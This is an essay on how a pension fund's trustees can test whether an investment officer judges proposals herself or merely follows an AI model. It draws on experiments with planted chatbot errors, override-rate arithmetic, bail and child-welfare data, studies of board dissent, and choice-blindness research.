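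The Dane County judge also heard from lawyers, whose information the researchers didn't have. A later trial in four Utah counties was closer to an investment officer's work. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that the judges there decided from files in an online system, with no hearing, and that the researchers obtained the same materials the judges saw. A fund that keeps the officer's complete papers for each proposal could likewise check whether the hidden and visible groups were alike.

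Even a randomised experiment can mislead if one decision affects the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how a trial's design can change the effect it estimates. For a board, an obvious danger is that the officer learns the model's rule. After seeing 50 recommendations, she may know that the model favours roads near growing towns, and apply that rule when the recommendation is hidden. The two groups would then look alike because the model had influenced both. Comparing her hidden cases from early and late in the year might reveal this, because her agreement with the model would rise, but it would also rise if she were getting better at her job.

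### Changing the advice in practice cases

Trustees can reverse the model's recommendation in practice cases, using invented proposals or old ones the manager has never seen, but they can't responsibly do so on a real purchase. They prepare two versions of a proposal, one with a recommendation to buy and one with a recommendation to reject. A manager who received both would notice, so the trustees need either several managers who each see one version, or pairs of closely matched proposals.

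The trustees learn more by changing the model's argument and keeping its verdict than by reversing the verdict alone, which mostly identifies people who follow the model, including those with good reasons to. In half the cases, the model's output might contain a sound valuation, and in the other half, one that counts the same toll revenue twice. A manager who assesses the arguments should accept the flawed valuations less often than the sound ones, while a manager who just repeats the model's output will accept both equally often.

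They can also vary the model's record. The briefing for one set of cases could truthfully describe a model that was right on 85% of past roads, and the briefing for another set a model that was right on 55%. A deferring manager should follow the better model more closely, even if she checks none of its answers. If she follows both equally, she isn't using the record. Blind-first recording and random withholding can't separate deference from mirroring in this way, because the model's record stays the same.

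Good practice cases are hard to write, since the writer has to understand toll roads and check that the flaws are neither obvious nor impossible to find. The officer also knows that no money depends on her answers and that the board is watching. A good result therefore shows that she can assess advice, but not that she does so when she is tired and has several other proposals to review.

### Planting errors

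A planted error is a recommendation that testers deliberately make wrong to see whether the person relying on it notices. It measures over-reliance by what that person does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat over-reliance as behaviour rather than a feeling or an attitude. If that is right, the trustees can't replace the test by asking the officer how much she trusts the model.

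The test has to include correct recommendations too, because a manager who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It also needs enough errors that a manager who does exercise some independent judgment is unlikely to miss them all by bad luck. The officer in the running example caught one in four of the model's mistakes. At that rate, she would miss every planted error 24% of the time if there were five, and about 6% of the time if there were ten.

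*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports well-known recent experiments with planted errors. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

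The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot. Those without it answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those who had it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. On Goldman's measure, their agreement had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.16. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it.

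The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people. The planted errors were mistakes that people make anyway, so many would have given the tempting answer without any help. Random assignment allows a rough correction. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions, and people consulted it on 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the other questions, it reduced the number of right answers by about 27 for every 100 consultations, far fewer than the 79.8% suggests. A board that plants errors should also give some of the same proposals to people without any recommendation, to find out how many would go wrong on their own.

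The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. Those with 30 seconds per question followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, and those with no time limit did so 74.6% of the time. Time pressure made people less accurate, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. A slower approval process might therefore improve an officer's decisions without making her more selective about the model's advice.

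In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Goldman's ratio was about 1.6 for the group with rewards and feedback, compared with 1.1 for the group without them. So people can get better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they have a reason to and can see their mistakes. This also complicates the test, because an officer who knows that the board is planting errors may pay more attention than she normally would.

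Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting the wrong answers "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accepted them without evaluating them. The results don't quite establish that, because someone who tried to check the chatbot's explanation and wrongly found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

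### When the manager would have said "I don't know"

A yes-or-no test can miss one effect of AI advice, because without the advice a manager might have postponed the decision. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or skip six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The experiments therefore combined withholding AI with planting errors, since some participants had no AI and the rest had AI that was nearly always wrong.

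In Study 1a, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. In Study 1b, which used advice recorded in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. The later studies also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one:

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
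|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4 the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and the pattern was much the same. Only Study 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents three results as if they came from one experiment, but the fall from 44% to 3% in willingness to say "I don't know" comes from Study 1b, the fall from 27% to 9% in accuracy comes from several studies pooled, and the rise from 30% to 76% in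 confidence comes from Study 2.

People with AI gave fewer correct answers in total, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as filling gaps. The participants didn't know that the advice was nearly always wrong. Three leading models that the researchers also tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that this can't have been sensible delegation. The experiments do show that people seldom noticed when the advice was wrong, and that small sums of money helped only a little.

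A pension fund's own test can let the officer answer "postpone" as well as "approve" or "reject". If she postpones 30 of 100 purchases to get a traffic count when the model's recommendation is hidden, but only 5 when she can see it, then seeing it has changed how much evidence she requires. A count of how often she agrees with the model could miss this change.

### An accidental test, and the case against deliberate ones

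A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides rare evidence from professionals making real decisions. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool to help staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. The tool scored each report from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss reports with the highest predicted risk that a child would have to leave home. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

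De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the tool's scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. The tool influenced decisions. Before its introduction, staff investigated 58% of the reports it would have placed in the highest category, and afterwards 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of all the reports it displayed in that category, but only 57% of those it had put there by mistake. When it displayed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose recalculated score was higher, and about 30% of the others.

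Staff may not have realised that any score was wrong. But they could hear the call and look up the family's records, which often gave them the correct version of the information the tool had garbled. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Their decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one because they had another source of evidence. Having that evidence seems a better safeguard than general suspicion of the tool, and a board can provide it by making sure its officer always receives the original documents along with the model's summary.

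Most of the errors were small, and the researchers could only study them afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial would not have been ethically feasible, because it would have meant deliberately giving hotline staff false scores about children at risk. Planting errors in a fund's live decisions is less shocking but open to a similar objection. If the officer misses a planted error, the fund may put pensioners' money into a bad road so that the trustees can test her judgment. The trustees owe duties to those pensioners, and would struggle to justify feeding false advice to the person who invests their money.

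The board could plan to stop the purchase before completion, but that would protect the fund only from false recommendations to buy. If the officer wrongly rejects a good road, another bidder may take it before anyone reveals the test. A false valuation may also reach a lender or an outside adviser, or stay in the files, where a later manager may rely on it. Once the officer learns that the board sometimes tampers with the model's output, she has good reason to trust it less, so the test changes the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

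A board should plant errors only in practice cases, and tell its managers beforehand that some of those cases will contain them. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, but they tell the screener almost immediately, and a passenger loses a few seconds at most. An investment decision has no similar moment when the board can reveal the error without doing harm.

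### From puzzles to purchases

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents the puzzle experiments as important for leaders in fields such as health care, law and consulting. The experiments give a board reason to test its managers, but their percentages are poor estimates of what a manager would do. Anyone can check the price of the ball in a minute with simple arithmetic, but an investment officer has no such check for traffic in 2040, which should make errors harder for her to catch. Her training, colleagues, extra time and concern for her career should help her.

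Few studies have tested people like the manager. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. Most of the experiments also had participants answer before they saw the AI's advice, so the results describe a more careful way of working than many managers follow. Expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a model's errors either. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented.

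Averages also hide large differences between people, and a board usually wants to know about one person. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all, and they did about as well as people without it. Frequent users with no time limit got 80.0% of questions right when the chatbot was set to be right and 20.4% when it was set to be wrong. The trustees can't tell from such results which kind of person their officer is, or assume that her successor will resemble her. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned to judge a report without a score, but an officer who has used a model since her first day at work may never have valued a road without one.

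## What disagreement with the model can and cannot prove

A manager who only repeated a model's output would never depart from it, so trustees looking for signs of judgment will turn to the cases where a manager disagreed with it. The officer in the running example overrode the model on 20 of 200 proposals, or 10%. The trustees can't tell from that rate alone whether she overrode it too rarely or too often.

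### Why no override rate is the right one

How often an officer overrides the model doesn't by itself show whether she is using her own judgment. An officer who follows all 200 of its recommendations may be signing without reading. Or she may have estimated each time how likely the model was to be wrong and never put the chance above 45%, in which case she used her judgment every time and was right to follow the model. An officer who overrides half the recommendations may be evaluating them critically or choosing at random.

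The right override rate also depends on the model. If the vendor releases a better version, a careful officer should override it less often, and a board that still expected a 10% override rate every year would be pushing her to override the model when it is right.

The trustees can learn more from which recommendations she overrode. She overrode 25% of the model's errors but only about 6% of its correct answers. If she had picked her 20 overrides at random, the probability that ten or more would be errors is less than 0.3%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference, although she was right no more often than the model.

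### When an override helps

For a yes-or-no question, let q be the chance that the model is wrong about this proposal, given everything the officer knows. She is right with probability 1 − q if she follows the recommendation and q if she overrides it, so overriding helps on average only if q is more than 1/2. A 40% chance of error is twice this model's average, but she should still follow the recommendation if she has to decide at once.

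The trustees can apply the same rule to her record. Let e be the model's error rate, a the share of its errors that she overrides, and b the share of its correct answers that she overrides. Her overrides increase the number of right decisions if:

a / b > (1 − e) / e

The model is wrong 20% of the time, so the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Her ratio is 25% divided by 6.25%, which is also 4, so she breaks even.

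A better model is harder to improve on. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the manager improves on it only if she is more than 9 times as likely to disagree when it is wrong as when it is right. If it is wrong 5% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. Suppose the fund buys a model that is right on 190 of 200 proposals, and her judgment is as good as before. She would correct two or three of the model's errors and overturn about twelve of its right answers. The trustees might think she had become careless, even though only the model had changed.

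The 50% threshold assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose a bad road loses the pensioners $30 million, and passing up a good one costs them $10 million. The officer should then reject a road that the model recommends if the chance that it is bad exceeds 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. She should buy a road that the model recommends rejecting only if the chance that it is good exceeds 75%. If a third of her refusals are right, the fund makes fewer right decisions than it would by following the model, but she still saves it money.

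Doubts below the threshold can also be useful. A 40% chance of error may justify paying for a fresh traffic count, but a board that records only overrides won't learn of such a doubt. The trustees could ask the officer to write her estimate of q beside each decision, and later check whether about 40% of the recommendations she marked at 40% were wrong.

A board would need years of records to judge whether an officer's overrides of the model are any good. Ten right out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. To distinguish reliably between an officer whose overrides are right 60% of the time and one whose overrides are right half the time, the board would need almost 200 overrides, or nearly ten years of them at 20 a year.

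### The price of departing from a default

Even when q is 60%, an officer may decide that overriding isn't worth the trouble. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses this problem by treating a recommendation as a default. Its decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one after an algorithm recommends one of them. She wants the same results as her employer, but she suffers an extra loss of her own if she departs from the recommendation and is wrong. The loss might come from an audit, a lawsuit or embarrassment. For example, a manager can explain an unsuitable hire more easily if the algorithm also recommended the candidate.

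If either kind of mistake costs the fund c, and the extra personal loss is Δ, their result implies that she will override only when:

q > (c + Δ) / (2c + Δ)

If blame adds no extra loss, the manager overrides the model once she is more than 50% sure it is wrong, as before. If the blame matters as much to her as the mistake itself, she waits until she is two-thirds sure. As the blame grows without limit, the confidence she needs approaches certainty.

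The manager bears the extra loss only if the override turns out badly. But she has to decide before she knows the outcome, so the fear of blame also prevents overrides that would have been right. An override with a 60% chance of success is a good decision that will look bad 40% of the time. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this fear never helps the employer, and that in some settings giving any recommendation leads to worse results than giving none.

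An officer whose overrides are almost always right may be too timid about overriding the model. Suppose one officer overrides it five times a year and is right every time, while another overrides it 30 times and is right on 20. The first adds five right decisions. The second adds a net ten, after subtracting her ten mistakes, although her success rate is only 67%. A board that rewarded the higher success rate would favor the officer who added less.

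The officer is also more likely to be blamed for buying against the model's recommendation than for refusing to buy against it. If she buys a road the model advised against and it fails, everyone can see the mistake, but if she rejects a good road it recommended, another investor buys it and the fund may never find out what it missed. Her overrides may therefore lean towards refusals, so trustees should count overrides that led to purchases separately from those that led to refusals.

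McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. A fund might hide the model's recommendation whenever the model estimates a 40% to 60% chance that a proposal is good. The officer would lose a little information, but with no default to depart from, she would have less reason to suppress what she knows.

### Bail in Kentucky

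A change in Kentucky's bail system made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* explains that judges there set bail during short phone calls with court staff. Staff used a simple checklist to rate a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high, and judges could already learn this rating before the change. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from it by saying a few words.

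The recommendation gave judges almost no new information about the defendant, but it changed their decisions. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail, about 30% before the law, rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, which came with no recommendation. Judges did not have to look at the risk level before the law, so some of the rise could have come from judges starting to check it. But Albright estimates that they had already consulted it in 81% of cases. The rise was also 14 points among people facing minor charges with no risk factors, about whom judges could have learned almost nothing from the risk level.

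Albright explains the judges' behavior by saying that the recommendation protected them from blame if a release went wrong. That fits the figures, but the judges may also have been deferring to the legislature, which had just told them what it wanted and had an authority over them that a software vendor does not have over a pension fund.

Judges still overrode more than half of the lenient recommendations. If they had followed every recommendation, about 95% of white defendants and 92% of Black defendants would have avoided money bail, but 46% and 37% did. These overrides don't suggest good judgment, because judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical risk scores.

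### Appointing someone to disagree

A board that doubts it will hear honest objections can require someone to object. The best-known method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not she agrees with it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award. A third either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. When participants then listed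 their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a further experiment, which measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter was more effective than a devil's advocate, even one known to hold the view she had to argue. According to Varol's (2018) summary of the research, groups with an appointed devil's advocate differed little in original thinking from groups with no dissenter.

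Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that someone who really disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, whereas people can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. An appointed advocate may still help a group whose members already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three allocate money between two alternatives. Groups became less inclined to keep backing a losing choice when their members initially preferred different alternatives and one of them also played devil's advocate.

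A board could instead ask a separate team to develop a rival plan from opposing assumptions, a method called dialectical inquiry. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared 25 groups on a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. A separate team also has an advantage for a pension fund because it can start before anyone tells it what the model recommended.

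Nemeth prefers the practice of an investment firm that, after deciding to buy, requires a written case against each purchase. Someone spends several days on the memo and then has to answer questions about it. She calls this "a clone of authentic dissent", according to Behavioral Scientist. Much of the benefit presumably came from the days of work, and a manager can now get a model to write the memo in a minute. The board would then have a good list of objections but no sign that the manager had thought about any of them.

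### How often directors vote no

Recorded votes can make a board look more passive than it is, because few directors vote no, which they have to do under their own names. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of Israeli companies. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, according to NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?*, a summary of the research. Boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time and had just one option in front of them on 99% of issues. However, in 63% of meetings the board asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's position.

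China has required listed companies to disclose independent directors' votes since 2004. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), found that at least one independent director opposed a proposal or abstained in about 0.6% of board meetings between 2004 and 2012. Of the proposals that drew such a vote, 92% passed anyway. Share prices fell by an average of 2.0% to 2.6% around the announcement of a dissenting vote, which investors evidently took as bad news about the company.

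Companies reappointed 44.6% of the dissenters in the sample, compared with 55.6% of the other directors. Dissenters later gained more seats on other boards, although *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports that directors who issued critical opinions tended to lose directorships. Directors were less likely to dissent in their first term than in their second, after which they could not be reappointed. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or in the 60 days before.

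Some of these directors probably disagreed long before they said so. So a unanimous vote is weak evidence that everyone agreed, just as an officer's signature is weak evidence that she had no doubts about the model's recommendation.

Because dissenting can hurt a director, one who votes no is more likely to mean it than a colleague assigned to play devil's advocate. But she may still have misjudged the proposal, or voted mainly for reasons other than the shareholders' benefit. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenting also protected directors from penalties if the company got into trouble, and that lawyers were the most likely to dissent, so some of them may have done it to protect themselves.

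### When AI supplies the objections

Some boards now get their objections from AI. Besides the director who has it argue against every deal, Birchall mentions a chief executive who has it play an activist investor, a shareholder who presses a company to change course. Brian Stafford, who runs the board software company Diligent, told Birchall that boards can avoid "awkward" arguments if nobody at the table has to play devil's advocate.

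AI does have some advantages as a devil's advocate. It has no seat to lose, and it can produce a fluent case against a deal in seconds. People who have to argue for something they don't believe often do it superficially, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). The paper also cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve groups' risk predictions under the right conditions. For the toll road, a model's output might show that the road's debt falls due in the same year as a large pension payment, which the officer and her staff had all overlooked.

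If an AI produces objections to every deal, the trustees learn nothing from the fact that it produced objections to this one. It would have done so whether the deal was good or bad, so Goldman's likelihood ratio is 1. The trustees can learn only from the content of the objections, particularly from whether someone can answer them. If the same model produced the recommendation, its objections may also omit whatever the recommendation omitted.

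A neutral question avoids part of this problem. Bell recalls the chief executive of Salesforce saying in 2018 that he brought an AI system called Einstein to his weekly staff meeting and asked it, "what do you actually think?" If a system could have endorsed a plan and didn't, its answer is some evidence against the plan.

When an AI model argues against a deal, its output doesn't show that any person disagreed, or would have. The minutes may state that the board considered the arguments against a purchase even though every director had decided to approve it before reading them. The board can check what the company did after the model raised objections. If the model has argued against forty deals and the company has never dropped one, renegotiated a price or asked for more information, the exercise has probably become a formality. If the company dropped three, someone apparently took those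 objections seriously, and the board can ask who that was.

People may also dismiss an objection because it comes from AI. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote or a contractor to hire, and the researchers steered the junior towards a different choice from the seniors. In one condition, an AI system posted its own counterarguments during the discussion. Juniors were more satisfied with the process, but the groups' final decisions were largely unchanged.

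In another arrangement, the junior could also send a private objection to the system, which reworded it and posted it as its own. This was supposed to protect juniors, but they felt less safe and more marginalised than without any AI. Their objections lost some of their force because they seemed to come from a machine. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

The roles and preferences were artificial, so trustees might treat an objection to a real purchase differently. An AI that raises objections may also help people who already disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior said that an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. A board that uses AI this way could ask any director who finds an objection convincing to raise it under her own name.

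### Dissent to fill a quota

Suppose the trustees require the officer to override at least 10% of the model's recommendations. If she has been copying the model, she can override 20 recommendations at random and keep copying the rest. If the trustees add a point for each right override and subtract one for each wrong one, she will score about −12, while the officer in the running example scores 0. Scoring therefore makes careless token dissent easy to spot, as long as the trustees learn how the proposals turned out.

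A more careful manager could do better without assessing any proposals by overriding the 20 recommendations with the lowest stated confidence. If the model's output puts the chance that each is right at 55%, and those estimates are accurate, about nine of her overrides will be right and 11 wrong. Her score of −2 would be hard to distinguish from the officer's 0. To catch this, the trustees should compare her results with the model's stated confidence. She would need clearly more than nine correct overrides on those 20 proposals to show that she had added anything.

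She could also refuse purchases whose later results the fund will never see. The trustees would then have to find out how at least a sample of the larger projects did for whoever bought them.

Scoring can backfire if it applies only to overrides, because the officer would then be safest never departing from the model. The trustees would have created the extra loss that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. They should count the 30 errors she shared with the model against her as heavily as the ten she made alone. They should also drop the quota, since it requires her to override recommendations even when she has no good reason to. With both changes, she has little to gain from staging disagreement, though she could still score well if a colleague quietly chose her overrides for her.

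## Asking the manager for reasons

Counting the officer's overrides can't show the trustees whether she used her own judgment if a colleague could have chosen the overrides for her. The trustees can instead ask her to explain a decision. Australia's business judgment rule already requires a director's belief to rest on her own reasoning. But a model can supply reasons as easily as recommendations, so a board needs to know which explanations are evidence of independent judgment.

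### What it means to respond to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out a useful standard in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that someone is morally responsible for an action only if the process that led to it was her own and responded to reasons. Responding to reasons takes two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise a sufficient reason to act differently, and reactivity is the ability to act on it.

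Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons (receptivity) than for acting on them (reactivity). The reasons a person would recognise must form a pattern that makes sense. An officer who would refuse a toll road at $500 million but accept the same road at $600 million fails this requirement, even though there is a price she would refuse. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the person would act on a sufficient reason. An officer who sees that a road is a bad purchase, but buys it to please the chief executive, can therefore still be responsible for the decision. A board wants more than someone it can blame, so it should expect an officer to act on good reasons most of the time.

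Their account also clears the officer in Frankfurt's example, who fails the reversal test only because a deputy stands ready to press her. Fischer and Ravizza consider the process that actually produced her decision, her own study of the road, and ask how it would have responded to different facts. The deputy played no part in that process, so his presence doesn't count against her.

A manager who copies a good model is harder to detect. If the road were a bad purchase, the model would probably recommend against it and she would reject it. Her decisions therefore vary with the reasons for and against a purchase, even though she recognises none of them. By asking about facts the model didn't have, directors can distinguish her from a manager who assessed the road herself. If a manager openly defers to the model, directors can instead ask what evidence would make her stop trusting it, and she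 should be able to name some.

### Questions to ask without notice

Directors would learn more by asking a manager which fact would reverse her decision than by asking why she supports a purchase, because the paper in front of them already gives the reasons. A manager who has weighed the purchase of a toll road should be able to name such a fact and give a rough limit, such as traffic below 17,000 cars a day. "Anything that materially changed the economics" would apply to any road, so it doesn't show that she has weighed this one.

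Directors can also ask what information the model lacked. To answer, the manager has to know what her staff gave the model and something relevant that they left out. For example, she might say that nobody entered the fund's need for cash next year. She might honestly answer "nothing" about a small purchase, but that answer suggests she had no information of her own to weigh against the model's recommendation.

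It also helps to ask the manager which alternative came second and how it was better than the chosen option. Directors often see only one option, as in the Israeli board minutes, so the manager may be the only person who compared any others. If she can't name a second choice, she may have asked the model about one option and never looked for another.

Finally, a director can pick an assumption from the paper and ask what changes if it is wrong. For example, the director might ask whether the manager would pay less, borrow less or abandon the deal if interest rates were two percentage points higher when the road's debt falls due. The manager needn't give an exact figure, but she should know which other numbers would change and in which direction.

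It is fine for the manager to know that questions are coming, but if she sees them beforehand, she can ask the model for answers. If the board asks the same questions every month, she will prepare for those. Directors should also question proposals they like, or the manager will take every question as a sign of disapproval and answer defensively.

### Two answers about an acquisition

Suppose a company's finance chief proposes buying a road-maintenance contractor for $90 million. The contractor earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from a highways contract that ends in two years. Her board paper, which she prepared with an AI model, lists "customer concentration" as a manageable risk. A director asks what would make her withdraw the proposal.

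The manager might answer that losing the highways contract would change her mind about buying the contractor. Without it, the company would be paying 15 times the contractor's yearly earnings, and she wouldn't go above 11. She has called the highways agency and learned that it will invite rival bids, so she wants to hold back $24 million of the price until the contractor wins the work again. The director asks what she would do if it won only half. She says that earnings would then be $8 million, so her limit would be $88 million, and she would still buy if the seller took $2 million off the price.

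Or she might answer that the main risk is customer concentration, which the paper covers, and that management considers it manageable given the strong strategic fit. She might add that it would be disappointing if the contractor kept only half the work, but that this would not change the strategic case.

The directors can check much of the answer about the highways agency. They can confirm the phone call, ask where the limit of 11 came from, and calculate that 11 times $6 million is $24 million less than the price. The manager also applied her limit to a case she hadn't expected. The answer about strategic fit only restates the paper and would suit almost any acquisition.

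Neither answer is conclusive. A colleague may have rung the agency and briefed the finance chief before the meeting. If she only restates the paper, she may still have thought hard about the deal but believe that her job is to defend the agreed text. The director can give her another chance to show her own judgment by asking for the highest price she would pay.

### When the model supplies the reasons

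A manager can ask a model for the twenty questions her directors are likeliest to put, and learn the answers.

Suppose managers who assessed a deal themselves answer such questions well 80% of the time, and managers who repeated a model's output do so 20% of the time. A good answer then multiplies by four the odds that a manager assessed the deal, and a poor one divides them by four. If coaching by a model raises the 20% to 60%, a good answer multiplies the odds by only 1.33, but a poor one still halves them. As coaching improves, directors should therefore give less weight to good answers but still worry about poor ones.

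Directors can make coaching less useful by asking follow-up questions that depend on the manager's last answer or on a fact another director has just raised. They can also ask everyone to close their laptops.

Rehearsal might also teach the manager to recognise a reason to withdraw. If she practises until she can work out how any change in the contract affects the price, she has that ability, even though she learned it from a model. The directors still won't know whether she used it when she recommended the deal a month earlier, because questioning is better evidence of what a manager understands at the meeting than of how she reached her decision. Evidence of her present understanding may be enough if the company hasn't signed the deal, because she can still change her mind.

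### People who defend choices they did not make

A manager can be sincere about her reasons and still be wrong about them. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they were given something other than what they chose.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then gave each participant the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 rounds, they secretly gave the participant the rejected photograph instead (In-Mind, *It's your choice!*). Across the experiment's versions, participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

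Hall et al. (2010) repeated the test with jam and tea. People sampled two varieties, picked one, then tried their choice again and explained it. Before the second sampling, the researchers secretly swapped the contents of the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had not actually chosen did not differ from genuine reasons in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, then compared the two sets of reasons by computer, counting words and measuring similarity of meaning, and found very few differences. A director who judges a manager's reasons by their conviction or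 detail is relying on signs that did not distinguish real reasons from invented ones.

Johansson told BPS that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch and were too polite to mention it. Trust does seem to play some part, because in later research people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. A manager has more reason to trust her own staff's papers than a stranger's photographs, so a board can take little reassurance from that finding.

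Choosing between faces or jams is very different from deciding on a $90 million acquisition. The participants had known their options for only a few moments, had nothing at stake, and were reporting a personal taste, which nobody could call mistaken. A finance chief who had argued against a deal for a month would surely notice if the final paper recommended it. The danger is greater when she is on her fortieth routine approval of the week, because she may read the model's reasons, agree with them and later remember them as her own.

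These experiments mainly discredit the question "why did you choose this?" The board can do better by writing down what the manager said would reverse her decision and watching what she does if it happens. If the highways agency gives the contract to a rival before the deal closes and she still wants to pay $90 million, either she has learned something new or the contract never mattered to her as much as she said. This also tests reactivity, which an interview can't do because people can easily promise to change their minds.

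### Good judges who explain badly

The psychologist Gary Klein tells of a fire commander who ordered his crew out of a burning house moments before the floor collapsed. The commander attributed the decision to a sixth sense. It emerged later that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire, because the main fire was in the basement. He had responded to good reasons, but he could not have explained them to a board.

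An experienced investment officer may dislike a seller without being able to say why. If the board rejects every decision she can't explain, it will lose some of her best judgments and teach her to invent respectable reasons for the others. It may also promote the managers who give the most fluent explanations, which a model can easily supply.

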